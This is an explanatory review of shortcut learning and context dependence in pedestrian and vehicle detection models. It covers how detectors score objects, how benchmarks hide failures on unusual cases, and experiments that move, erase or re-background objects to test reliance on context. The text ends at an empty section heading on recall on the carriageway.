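# Spurious features and shortcut reliance in pedestrian and vehicle detection models

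## What detectors do and what counts as a shortcut

An object detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score. Driver-assistance and automated driving systems run detectors on camera images to locate the road users they must brake for or steer around. Most current detectors are deep neural networks. Developers train them on street images in which annotators have marked the correct boxes, then compare them on benchmarks, which usually consist of similar images kept out of training.

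Pedestrians in such images mostly stand upright on pavements, and cars mostly stand on asphalt. A detector can score well by using these regularities along with, or in place of, the appearance of the person or the car. A spurious feature is a property of the image that correlates with the label in the training data but may not do so where the system operates. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. It works on the benchmark but fails when the feature is absent or misleading. In driving, the detector may miss a person in an unusual place, and a good benchmark score gives little indication of this risk.

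### From street image to boxes

In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) built a simple detector that takes street images 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high. Each image first enters a backbone, a network already trained to classify images. The backbone and a few added layers turn the pixels into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the image around that point. Small output networks called heads then process the grid. One scores each cell for the presence of a pedestrian's centre, another estimates the pedestrian's height, and a third corrects the position of the centre. Together they produce many candidate boxes with confidence scores, often several for the same person.

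Two filters then reduce the number of candidates. A confidence threshold discards every candidate that scores too low. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, deleting the boxes that overlap it beyond a set limit, and repeating this with the boxes that remain. The detector probably outputs one high-confidence box for the woman. It can miss the man because the heads may produce no candidate for him, his candidate may fall below the threshold, or suppression may delete his box as a duplicate of the box around someone standing next to him.

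Detectors differ in how they produce candidates. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, proposes regions that might hold an object and then classifies and refines each one, while one-stage detectors predict classes and boxes in a single pass. DETR uses a transformer to output a set of boxes directly and needs no duplicate removal (*Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models*, 2026). In the one-stage YOLO family, YOLOv10 also avoids duplicate removal, using a branch that learns a single prediction per object (*Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). All these designs score a location from the features computed for it, so the scores depend on what goes into those features.

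### Why the features of a box include its surroundings

Because bounding boxes are rectangular, they include some background around each pedestrian. Feifel and colleagues flag a pedestrian as possibly occluded only when the person's pixels fill less than 60% of the box, so up to 40% of an unflagged box can be background.

The larger cause is the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a given unit of the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that each added layer widens this region by a fixed amount, while subsampling (shrinking the grid between layers) multiplies it. A unit deep in the network can therefore depend on an area much bigger than a distant pedestrian. For simplified networks, they proved that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the region in a bell curve,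 and that the width of the influential part grows with the square root of the number of layers. The kerb at a pedestrian's feet should therefore matter more than a building across the road.

The amount of context a detector sees also depends on the object's size. *Decoupled Classification Refinement* (2018) pointed out that Faster R-CNN uses the same size window for every object, so the window includes a lot of context around a small object and may not fit all of a large one.

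Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, directly measured how much an object's surroundings leak into its features, though for image retrieval (finding other pictures of the same kind of object) rather than detection. They kept the pixels inside an object's exact outline, painted everything else grey, and averaged only the features inside the outline. If those features depended only on the object, the grey paint would have changed nothing. Across ten backbones, retrieval accuracy fell to between 28% and 67% of its full-image value. The largest third of objects kept 80% of their accuracy on average, and the smallest third kept 20%. A convolutional network kept 66% and a comparable transformer kept 59%, so the leak does not depend on the transformer's attention mechanism. The grey paint itself caused some of the loss, because it enters the features just as the original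 scene did, but swapping in a different real scene also changed the features.

### How benchmarks count errors

Benchmarks match reported boxes to annotated ones using intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotated pedestrian box measures 40 by 100 pixels and the detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 3,000 pixels and the total area is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Pedestrian benchmarks usually require more than 0.5, so this counts as a hit. A shift of 20 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.33, which counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm.

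A real object without a matching box is a false negative. The miss rate is the share of real objects that are false negatives, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve. Pedestrian benchmarks often use the log-average miss rate instead, which is the geometric mean of the miss rate at nine settings, from one false positive per hundred images to one per image.

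Each of these scores is an average over whichever objects the benchmark includes. The usual "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a street dataset, includes only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible, and Feifel and colleagues show that this excludes some people standing directly in front of the car. They separated the clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, the emergency braking distance they calculated for 30 km/h. There were 348 of these and 1,269 farther away. One of their four designs ranked second on the standard score but last on nearby pedestrians when the score counted only false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian.

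### Where shortcuts come from

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a toy task. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when they moved the shapes, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller. A test set drawn from the same source, however large, can't show which of these rules a network has learned.

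*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides spurious correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds appear mostly against water. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling can remove the signature but not the pavement behind pedestrians, because a faithful sample of city streets will show it too.

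A network can use a spurious feature even when the real object is also in the picture, partly because training lowers the average error without restricting which features the network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In artificial datasets with two features, linear models showed little bias, but networks with just one hidden layer of non-linear units over-relied on the easier, less reliable feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (2023) found shortcuts even when another feature predicted the label perfectly, and traced them to a preference in standard training for wide margins between examples and the decision boundary. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that shortcuts can persist after margins are controlled, so margins cannot be the whole cause. Shortcut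 reliance appears repeatedly in this work, but the theory is unsettled and all of the studies concern classification.

More data can reduce reliance on a shortcut, depending on what the data contains. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which favours the rule that minimises the combined length of the rule and the data described using it. "Upright thing on a pavement" is a short rule for identifying pedestrians. If 5% of pedestrians are elsewhere, a dataset of 1,000 pedestrians has 50 exceptions and a dataset of 100,000 has 5,000. At some point, a longer rule about human bodies gives a shorter total description than the short rule and its exceptions. If the dataset has no pedestrians off the pavement, the short rule has no exceptions and more of the same data will never displace it. The theory also allows extra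 data to have the opposite effect, by making complicated and unreliable cues from the environment worth learning.

### Two basic tests

To check whether a detector relies on context, we can write the image as x = (o, c), where o is the object and c is the context, meaning everything else in the image. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) uses similar notation.

- **Change c and keep o.** If the detector reports the pedestrian in (o, c) but not in (o, c′), the detection depended on the context. A background swap does this, as does an object transplant, which pastes the object into another scene.
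- **Remove o and keep c.** If the detector still reports a pedestrian where there is none, the context was sufficient by itself. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses this as its criterion for a harmful spurious feature in image classification, with the example of a classifier that reports a hummingbird when the picture shows only a bird feeder.

Changing the context around an object tests for false negatives, and removing the object tests for false positives, so a detector can pass one test and fail the other.

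Zlotnikov and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, rather than driving scenes, and tested five detectors on the results. False negatives per image rose by between 90% and 227%, while false positives fell. AP changed much less. Faster R-CNN missed more than three times as many objects but kept about 89% of its AP. A large relative rise in misses from a low starting point lowers recall by only a few points, and fewer false positives help keep precision up.

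They also ranked the new backgrounds by how well they suited the object, using a score for how much more or less often the object and that type of scene appear together than they would by chance. In the least suitable fifth, the share of objects with any candidate box in the right place fell by 22.5%, but the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only about 3%. Most of the lost objects had no correctly placed candidate box even before the detector applied its confidence threshold, so lowering the threshold would not recover them.

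Cutting and pasting leaves traces that could cause detection errors, so the team also examined unedited photographs. Objects in the least suitable scenes had 29% to 66% more false negatives than objects in moderately suitable ones. Editing artefacts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the effect, but unedited photographs do not show the same object in different scenes, and objects in odd places may also be smaller or harder to see. Detection was also slightly worse in the most suitable scenes than in moderately suitable ones, which would be unexpected if detection simply improved as the context became more familiar.

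Neither test reaches spurious features that lie within the object's own outline, such as its texture or colour.

### When the use of context is a defect

A detector should not ignore context. Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025), in *Context in object detection*, a review of more than 265 publications, give the example of a blurred keyboard that nobody could identify alone but that is obvious in front of a monitor. The man behind the van is a similar case. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by type and confirmed that small and occluded people are hard to detect. Context helps most in these cases. When *Exploring Person Context and Local Scene Context for Object Detection* (2015) added context to a detector, the newly detected objects tended to be small or heavily occluded, though the overall gain was small. Barnea and Ben-Shahar (2017),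 in *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection*, offer one reason, which is that the context they tested could not correct badly placed boxes.

People also use context. Geirhos and colleagues note that humans recognise objects faster in expected surroundings but lose much less accuracy than networks do when those surroundings are missing.

Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers and found that only 4% relied on a causal definition. The most common objection, in 44% of papers, was that the correlation would not generalise, though the papers rarely specified to which data it should. Others objected that the correlation was irrelevant to the task, that a human would not use it, or that it caused harm.

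In driving, sensitivity to context is a defect only when the correlation behind it fails inside the system's operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, time of day and traffic in which its developers designed it to function. The link between pedestrians and pavements fails on any city street where people cross, and those are the people a car is most likely to hit. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can list every relevant property of an open road. This criterion is therefore incomplete, because developers will not know in advance all the correlations that can fail.

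An invented example shows how easily a benchmark can hide such a defect. Of 1,000 pedestrians in a test set, 950 are on the pavement and 50 on the carriageway. The detector has a recall of 95% on the pavement and 60% on the carriageway:

(950 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.60) / 1,000 = (902.5 + 30) / 1,000 = 93.25%

A detector that finds 95% of 950 people on pavements and 60% of 50 people on the carriageway has an overall recall of 93.25%. That looks good, but it would still be 90.25% if the detector missed everyone on the carriageway. A detector with 93% recall in both places would rank lower overall, although it would miss an average of 3.5 people on the carriageway instead of 20. The gap between 95% and 60% does not prove that context is the cause, since people on the carriageway may also be blurred or partly hidden by cars. If recall rises when a background swap puts the same 50 people on a pavement,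 context is the likely explanation.

In safety engineering, the low recall on the carriageway is a functional insufficiency, a term from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It means a limitation of a function as specified or built, as opposed to a fault in hardware or software, and in this case every component works as its developers built it. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the scene that turns a functional insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Here the condition is a person stepping off the kerb into the path of the car, and the hazardous behaviour is the car's failure to brake.

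## Moving objects into other scenes

Detectors can lose an object when its surroundings change, even if none of the object's own pixels do. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, demonstrated this with object transplants. Their detectors are now old, but later tests follow much the same steps:

1. Pick two random photographs from COCO and record what the detector finds in the first.
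2. Cut one object out of the second photograph along the outline that COCO's annotators drew, so that no background comes with it.
3. Paste the object into the first photograph, run the detector again and compare the new boxes with the recorded ones.
4. Move the object 10 pixels and repeat, until it has been everywhere it fits inside the frame.

A typical photograph yields about a thousand test images. The team skipped objects too large to move around and objects too small to recognise without their context.

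In one series of images, an elephant was moved across a living room. The detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, had an AP of 43% on COCO, the highest of the five models tested. It missed the elephant at many positions and reported a chair instead at one. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books, and it relabeled a chair as a couch. Such changes occurred even for objects that the inserted object did not overlap.

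To measure how often a transplant disturbs the rest of the scene, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 photographs and moved the object in steps of 5 pixels. At each position they paired the old boxes with new boxes of the same class so that the total overlap was as large as possible, and computed a match score:

S = (sum of the overlaps of all pairs) / max(n′ − 1, n)

Here n is the number of boxes in the original photograph and n′ is the number after the transplant. Subtracting one from n′ leaves out the box around the transplanted object. Suppose the detector finds four objects in the original photograph, then finds the elephant and only three of those four after the transplant. If each of the three has an overlap of 0.9 with its original box, the score is 2.7 / 4 = 0.675, so the position counts as disturbed at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.5. The table gives the share of disturbed positions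 at each threshold.

| Positions counted | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| All, ignoring changes of class | 6.6% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
| Transplant covers at most 20% of any original object | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Transplant covers no original object | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

The strictest thresholds mostly pick up small shifts of a box, which would hardly affect how a car drives. At a threshold of 0.5, the transplanted object disturbed other detections at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% when it covered nothing. Most of the disturbance therefore came from hiding things, which would cause errors in any detector. The 4.5% is more concerning because nothing was hidden, though it is an average over just 29 photographs. The paper also describes the threshold in a second way,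 as the minimum overlap for a single pair of boxes, so the percentages do not translate exactly into numbers of lost objects. The team did not count how often detectors missed the transplanted object itself, which would be more like missing a pedestrian in an unusual place.

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) reports a much larger test on eight detectors, four of them commercial services. The inserted objects never overlapped existing ones and were excluded from the comparison, but other detections still changed in 38,345 of 292,206 images (13%). In a smaller trial, inserting a bird close to an existing object caused errors in 17% of images, against 10% for random positions. That fits the theory that nearby pixels influence a feature more than distant ones. The 13% does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary scenes, because the procedure searched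 for positions that cause errors. Some of the changes may also have been corrections, because the procedure compared each output with the detector's own earlier output instead of with annotations.

### Why an untouched object can change

Rosenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a photograph of a partly visible cat, which the one-stage detector YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. The label stayed "zebra" when they blacked out everything outside the detected box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside it. When they filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". So pixels around the cat, both inside and outside the box, affected its label. This result comes from one photograph, and noise is a harsher test than a real scene.

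They called the effect feature interference and suspected that it lay behind most of what they had seen. It is the same leak from surroundings into features that Meivar and Avidan later measured for image retrieval. But they listed several other possible causes:

- **Non-maximum suppression.** If the transplant partly hides object A, the detector may drop A's box. A box for object B that A's box had suppressed can now survive, and it may suppress another box in turn. The change can travel across the image this way.
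- **Subsampling.** Shrinking the feature grid makes a network sensitive to small shifts, so moving an object by a few pixels can alter the result whatever the scene.
- **Learned context.** Elephants and books may never appear together in the training photographs, and the network may have learned which things go together.
- **Abrupt edges.** The cut outline creates a boundary that rarely occurs in a natural photograph.

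Only learned context is a shortcut in the sense used here. If suppression or subsampling were the cause, more varied training scenes would help little.

### ContextShift: five current detectors

Zlotnikov and colleagues built their ContextShift benchmark from 4,952 COCO photographs and ran five detectors on it: the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLO26M, and the transformers Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE. Only Faster R-CNN belongs to a family that uses non-maximum suppression, so suppression cannot fully explain any failures that all five share.

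The mildest edits keep the photograph and change one object in it, with an inpainting network filling the hole it leaves. Rotating the object raised false negatives by 94% on average, and shrinking it raised them by 106%, while enlarging it made it slightly easier to detect. The two increases are weak evidence about context, because a small or tilted object also looks different. Moving the object within the same photograph is a cleaner test, and it raised false negatives by only 16% on average. (The paper's summary gives this average as a fall of 16%, but the figures for the individual detectors average to a rise.)

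A second group of edits replaces the whole background with an artificial one. Plain colours raised false negatives by 13% on average, smooth gradients by 20%, and blurry noise by 32%.

Finally, the team placed objects in real scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 types of place. Their score for how well a type of place p suits an object o is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

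NPMI(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o) P(p))] / −log P(o, p)

P(o) is the share of photographs that contain the object, P(p) the share that show the place, and P(o, p) the share with both. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs contain a boat, 100 show a harbour and 50 show both. If the two were independent, the expected share with both would be 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 20 photographs. The actual share is 0.05, so the score is log(0.05 / 0.02) / −log(0.05) = 0.31. If 20 photographs showed both, the score would be 0, and if 5 did, it would be −0.26. The scale runs from −1 for things that never appear together to 1 for things that always do. In the benchmark, pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with zen gardens.

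Places365 had no object labels, so the team counted objects by running another detector, YOLO-World, on 1.8 million photographs. Scores based on its counts correlated at between 0.68 and 0.78 with scores computed from the five tested detectors' own output. The YOLO-World scores are therefore usable, but they reflect some of that detector's mistakes.

The table shows the change in each detector's false negatives. The column for all photographs counts one randomly chosen object per photograph, and the last column includes only photographs with a single object.

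| Detector | Moved within its photograph | Plain colour background | New real scene, all photographs | New real scene, single-object photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +41% | +43% | +72% | +227% |
| D-FINE | +21% | +11% | +57% | +152% |
| RF-DETR | +12% | +9% | +51% | +184% |
| Deformable DETR | +9% | +6% | +27% | +90% |
| YOLO26M | 0% | −3% | +24% | +159% |

These are relative changes, so the number of extra misses depends on the starting point. A 227% rise takes a detector from 10 misses per 100 objects to about 33, or from 2 misses to between 6 and 7. Different starting points may explain much of the gap between the last two columns, because photographs with several objects tend to contain more small and hidden ones, which detectors often miss anyway. A 72% rise from 30 misses adds about as many misses as a 227% rise from 10.

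On the single-object photographs, the detectors also returned between 31% and 44% fewer boxes. Zlotnikov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that detectors miss objects in unfamiliar scenes instead of confusing one object with another. However, part of the drop is due to the study's design, because they chose replacement scenes without detectable objects, which left fewer things to cause false positives. The missing boxes around real objects are better evidence for their interpretation.

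The size of the rise depends heavily on which scenes the object is moved into. The headline figures average evenly over the range of NPMI scores, so very unsuitable scenes strongly affect them. When the team ordered the scenes by a score based only on the spelling of their names, which is unrelated to their appearance, false negatives rose by 40% to 126%. When they used the raw frequency with which COCO's captions mention an object and a place together, the change ranged from a 15% fall to a 23% rise, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than in the original photographs. A figure such as 227% therefore can't be assumed to hold for a different mix of scenes.

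Detection was best in moderately suitable scenes. The share of objects with a correctly placed candidate box fell by only 3.6% in the middle fifth of scenes, compared with 9.9% in the most suitable fifth and 22.5% in the least suitable. The team suggests that detectors learn a narrow range of appearances for objects in familiar scenes, such as the usual lighting and size of a car on a street, and that a pasted car falls outside that range. This cannot be the full explanation, because unedited photographs also show a dip in the most suitable scenes, though a smaller one. Another possible cause is that very typical scenes, such as car parks for cars, are crowded, with many objects small or half hidden.

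### Whether pasted edges cause the failures

The main objection to all of these tests, which Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves raised, is that the detector may be reacting to the cut outline and not to the new scene. They also copied objects to another place in the same photograph, which avoids unfamiliar combinations of categories, and detections still changed. A cow's foot near a television was detected as a remote control, and the lower part of a plant near someone's hand as a cup or a handbag. These results suggest that unfamiliar combinations are not the only cause. The cut outlines could still be a cause, because all four photographs shown had hard outlines.

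ContextShift has better controls. Before placing an object in a real scene, Zlotnikov and colleagues trimmed a pixel from its outline to remove traces of the old background, softened the boundary, adjusted the object's brightness by up to 15% to match the new scene, and blurred it slightly. They then repeated the experiment with five strengths of blending, from raw cut-and-paste to heavy smoothing, on 32,370 combinations of object and scene. The number of misses varied with the blending, so the edges have some effect. But at every strength, detectors missed more objects in less suitable scenes, and the edges would not produce that pattern if they looked equally artificial in every scene.

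The objects moved within their own photographs provide another check, although the team did not present them as one. These objects were also cut out and pasted, and each move left a repaired hole in the photograph. Yet every detector lost a smaller share of them than it did when the background changed to another real scene. The comparison is imperfect because only 1,355 photographs had room for the move, and an object blends in more easily with the light and colours of its own photograph.

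Tests on unedited photographs are more convincing than tests with pasted objects. In ContextShift's unedited COCO photographs, detectors also missed more objects in unsuitable scenes. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also sorted unedited COCO photographs, but by which objects appeared together rather than by type of place. Its NPMI scores therefore describe pairs of objects, so a toaster is typical beside a microwave but not near a car. AP was lower with atypical companions for every detector tested, by 9.5 points for the smaller version of the transformer Co-DINO, by 5.4 for a larger one, and by 6.3 for Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in a text prompt.

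Using unedited photographs brings back the problem that objects in unusual combinations may be harder to see. One of the team's results suggests this. They took a Co-DINO model trained on COCO and tested it on photographs from a different dataset, Objects365. The gap between common and rare pairs was 2.4 points when they ranked pairs by how often the objects appear together in COCO, and 4.6 points when they used the frequencies in Objects365. If the model had only learned COCO's pairings, the COCO ranking should have produced the larger gap.

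Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 complete images from text descriptions to control what appears in each scene. The generator draws the object together with its surroundings, so there is no pasted outline. With no other objects present, Co-DINO's AP was 90.8 in typical settings and 87.9 in atypical ones. With four other objects, it was 85.5 and 77.3, respectively. In this test, unusual neighbouring objects reduced AP more than an unusual background did.

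Generated images can have rendering defects, so the team asked people to list what they saw in an earlier version of the scenes. People named the main object in 98% of scenes without other objects and in 97% of scenes whose objects never appear together in COCO's training photographs. An image classifier's score fell from 98% to 67% between the same two sets. Rendering defects are therefore unlikely to explain the classifier's failures, though the team did not compare people with a detector.

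Researchers can also keep a real object and generate only its surroundings. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,127 COCO photographs, using an image generator that paints up to the object's outline. The detector Mask R-CNN had an AP of 58.0 on the originals, 48.1 with coloured backgrounds and 45.8 with textured ones. The researchers judged detectors to be more resilient than image classifiers, but they based this on looking at examples.

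These experiments suggest that pasted edges alone do not cause the failures. The edges probably exaggerate the failures in the crudest transplants, though, and no single test both removes them and shows the identical object in two real scenes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues and Zlotnikov and colleagues both used everyday photographs rather than driving footage. The 30 categories in ContextShift's single-object test include people, cars, buses and bicycles, but the replacement scenes can be any kind of place, including ones where a car's camera would never record a bus, such as a pizzeria. The context changes that matter on a road are smaller, such as a person on the carriageway instead of the pavement. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, came closer to this by painting unusual objects into real street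 images. They found that whether a detector missed an object depended more on where it was in the image than on what it was.

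## How road scenes influence what is detected

In Cityscapes, a standard set of street images in which annotators labelled every pixel, road covers more of the picture than any other class, and cars nearly always stand on it. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) argue in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation* that a network will therefore learn to recognise roads before cars. Roads look simple and vary little, and once the network recognises them, it can use them as evidence that a car is nearby. The order of learning is a conjecture, but the researchers also tested whether a trained detector depends on the road.

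### Suppressing the road inside the network

The test works on the detector's feature maps, using a two-stage detector trained on Cityscapes:

1. Run the detector on a street image and record the boxes.
2. Use the pixel labels to find the cells of the feature map that cover the road.
3. Set the values in those cells to zero at the second layer of the backbone.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the new boxes with the recorded ones.

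The later layers combine neighbouring cells, so the zeros also affect the features computed for a car on the road. If the detector relied only on the car, this should make little difference.

Son and colleagues measure the effect with a drop rate:

drop rate = (objects found before − objects still found after) / annotated objects

If a detector finds 76 of 100 annotated cars, but only 60 of them once the road is removed, the drop rate is 0.16. The team also normalised the drop rates to show which type of background matters most to each type of object. Normalising can make a weak link look strong. In Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-rendered driving scenes, cars had their strongest normalised link with buildings, but the drop rate was only 0.03.

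In Cityscapes, most types of object had strong links with the road. To see how the effect varies with size, the team converted the fall in performance ΔD, which runs from 0 to 1, into a loss of information:

loss = −log(1 − ΔD)

With natural logarithms, a fall of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a fall of 90% gives 2.3. Suppressing the road caused a much higher loss than suppressing the sky, and the loss generally shrank as the object's box grew. Small vehicles, which are mostly distant, therefore depended on the road the most. This agrees with Meivar and Avidan's finding that small objects lose more when their surroundings disappear. The paper plots the relationship between box size and loss but doesn't list figures for each size, so it does not show how far away a car must be before the road matters.

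The comparison between road and sky does not control for distance from the car. The road touches the car's tyres, while the sky is usually farther away, and nearby cells influence a feature more than distant ones do. Zeroing any region next to the car might therefore cause losses, whether or not the network had learned that cars belong on roads. A fairer comparison would zero patches of equal size at equal distances from the car.

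The strongest links tended to involve the background that filled the most pixels. This was road in Cityscapes and in images from the driving simulator CARLA, and vegetation in KITTI, a set of real driving images from Karlsruhe. Networks may learn the most common background, or erasing a larger region may simply do more damage. Neither explanation fits Virtual KITTI well, because objects there had links with sky and buildings, though neither dominated the images. Son and colleagues did not statistically test the relationship between background size and link strength.

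The paper's CARLA example is weaker evidence. In a simulated street, the YOLOv8 detector found three of the four vehicles, but only one after the team masked the road. An attention map for an older detector also highlighted the road in front of the cars more than the cars themselves. Both are single illustrations, and a masked road looks unlike anything in normal training images, which may explain some of the missed vehicles.

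### Moving to another dataset

A detector that depends on the road may fail when the roads look different. This matters for domain adaptation, which adjusts a detector trained on one set of images to work on another, usually without new labels. Son and colleagues trained a detector for cars, trucks and buses on Cityscapes. Its AP was 53.7 on Cityscapes, 41.1 on simulated images from CARLA, and 37.8 on Cityscapes images with dense artificial fog. A detector trained on CARLA reached 88.6 there, so the simulated images were not hard in themselves.

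The team then examined whether the cars or their backgrounds differed more between datasets, and found that the answer depended on how much of the background they included. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is roughly the squared distance between the average features of two groups. At the last backbone layer, when they included all the background that had influenced the detections, the discrepancy between Cityscapes and CARLA was 32.4 for backgrounds and 3.3 for cars. Between the training and validation images of Cityscapes, it was 0.8 for backgrounds and 0.2 for cars. When they included only the most strongly activated background, the discrepancy between Cityscapes and CARLA was 0.01 for backgrounds and 1.3 for cars.

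Many adaptation methods try to make the features of objects match across datasets. Son and colleagues conclude that the background also has to match, or the detector has to depend on it less. They add that adaptation can create new context bias. A detector trained with ALDI++, a leading adaptation method, using foggy Cityscapes images showed stronger links between objects and backgrounds than the unadapted detector. The fall in AP on CARLA is weaker evidence, since simulated cars also look different from real ones.

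In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) tested the same idea more directly by cutting the road users out of street images and blending them into random photographs from a collection of 20,000 backgrounds. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for detectors trained on Cityscapes.

| Detector | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, random background | KITTI, original | KITTI, random background |
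|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 backbone | 65.4 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 31.3 |
| ResNet-50 with ALDI++ | 70.1 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 31.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 backbone | 39.9 | 9.2 | 24.8 | 10.7 |

The two ResNet-50 detectors lost 19 to 22 points on Cityscapes. In relative terms, that is far more than Faster R-CNN lost in ContextShift, though the two tests used different objects and backgrounds. The figures also include the effects of blending and of non-street backgrounds.

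Son and colleagues blame pooling, which reduces each small block of values to a single value and so mixes object with background at the object's edge. They built a version of the detector whose pooling averages only the object's values or only the background's, whichever are in the majority in the block. With a ResNet-50 backbone, its AP fell from 73.6 to 59.8 on the random backgrounds, a smaller loss than the ordinary detector's. However, this version receives the annotated outlines during testing as well as training, and these reveal where the objects are. When the outlines were about 10% too large or too small, its AP on the original images fell to 65.6 or 64.0, about the same as the ordinary detector's 65.4. The advantage may therefore come from the outlines, and Son and colleagues have not shown that pooling causes the dependence on context.

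### Erasing a car to see what happens to the road

Objects also influence how models classify the surfaces around them. The evidence comes from semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "sidewalk", instead of drawing boxes. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, erased one object at a time from an image, filled the hole with an inpainting network, and checked whether the labels elsewhere changed.

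They used ADE20k, a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, and erased only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because the inpainting network struggled with bigger holes. For each class, they compared the predicted region with the annotated one using IoU, before and after the edit. Their measure for the effect of erasing object b on class a is:

AR(a, b) = images in which the IoU of a changes by at least α / images containing both a and b

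Here α is a fixed threshold. If 200 images contain both a car and a pavement, and erasing the car changes the pavement's IoU by at least α in 44 of them, the result is 22%.

Erasing cars affected the network's labelling of the road in 21% of cases and of the pavement in 22%. In one example, the network labelled part of the road as pavement after the car was erased. These figures include improvements as well as errors, though Shetty and colleagues found that most changes across all classes were for the worse. Some dependencies were harmless. For example, erasing a plant affected the labelling of its pot in 50% of cases, often because the network relabelled the empty pot as a rubbish bin, which it resembled.

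An inpainted patch could disturb a network even if the missing object did not matter, so the team checked for this. Each class was sensitive to only a few kinds of removal, whereas a general reaction to inpainting should have appeared for every kind. The team also left the object in place and inpainted a patch of the same shape at the mirrored position in the image. In the examples they show, the labels hardly changed. This is a better control than most of the transplant tests had, because both images are edited by the same amount.

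Unedited photographs gave a similar result. The network's IoU for road was 0.86 in the 258 images with cars and 0.68 in the 149 images without them. For pavement, it was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. Part of this gap may come from differences between the places, since a street without cars may also have fainter kerbs or an unusual surface. The erasure test avoids that problem, but it does not measure how much of the gap is due to the cars.

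More accurate networks were no less sensitive to erased objects. On a poster about the same work, Shetty and colleagues list four architectures with average IoU over all classes from 0.32 to 0.42. Erasing cars affected the segmentation of the pavement in 18% of cases for the least accurate network and 22% for the most accurate. Training on images with erased objects reduced this sensitivity.

If a driving system uses the segmentation to decide whether a person is standing on the road or on the pavement, mislabelling the road as pavement could make someone on an empty road seem safely out of the way. Shetty and colleagues warn that the dependence could be catastrophic in self-driving cars, but they did not test a driving system.

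Classification experiments on COCO tested whether a classifier gives an object's class a lower score when the object is erased than when the object remains and any one of its companion objects is erased. The classifier failed this test in 34% of cases. For computer mice, it failed in more than 90%, despite an AP of 0.88 for that class. Classifiers also made this error with people. In one photograph, the score for "person" was higher with the small person erased and a kite still visible than with the person present and the kite erased.

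Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *CausalVAD* that a driving model may learn to use a pram as a cue for a pedestrian, because the two often appear together in training data. They offer this as an illustration of the problem their training method addresses, not as a measured effect.

### Recall on the carriageway

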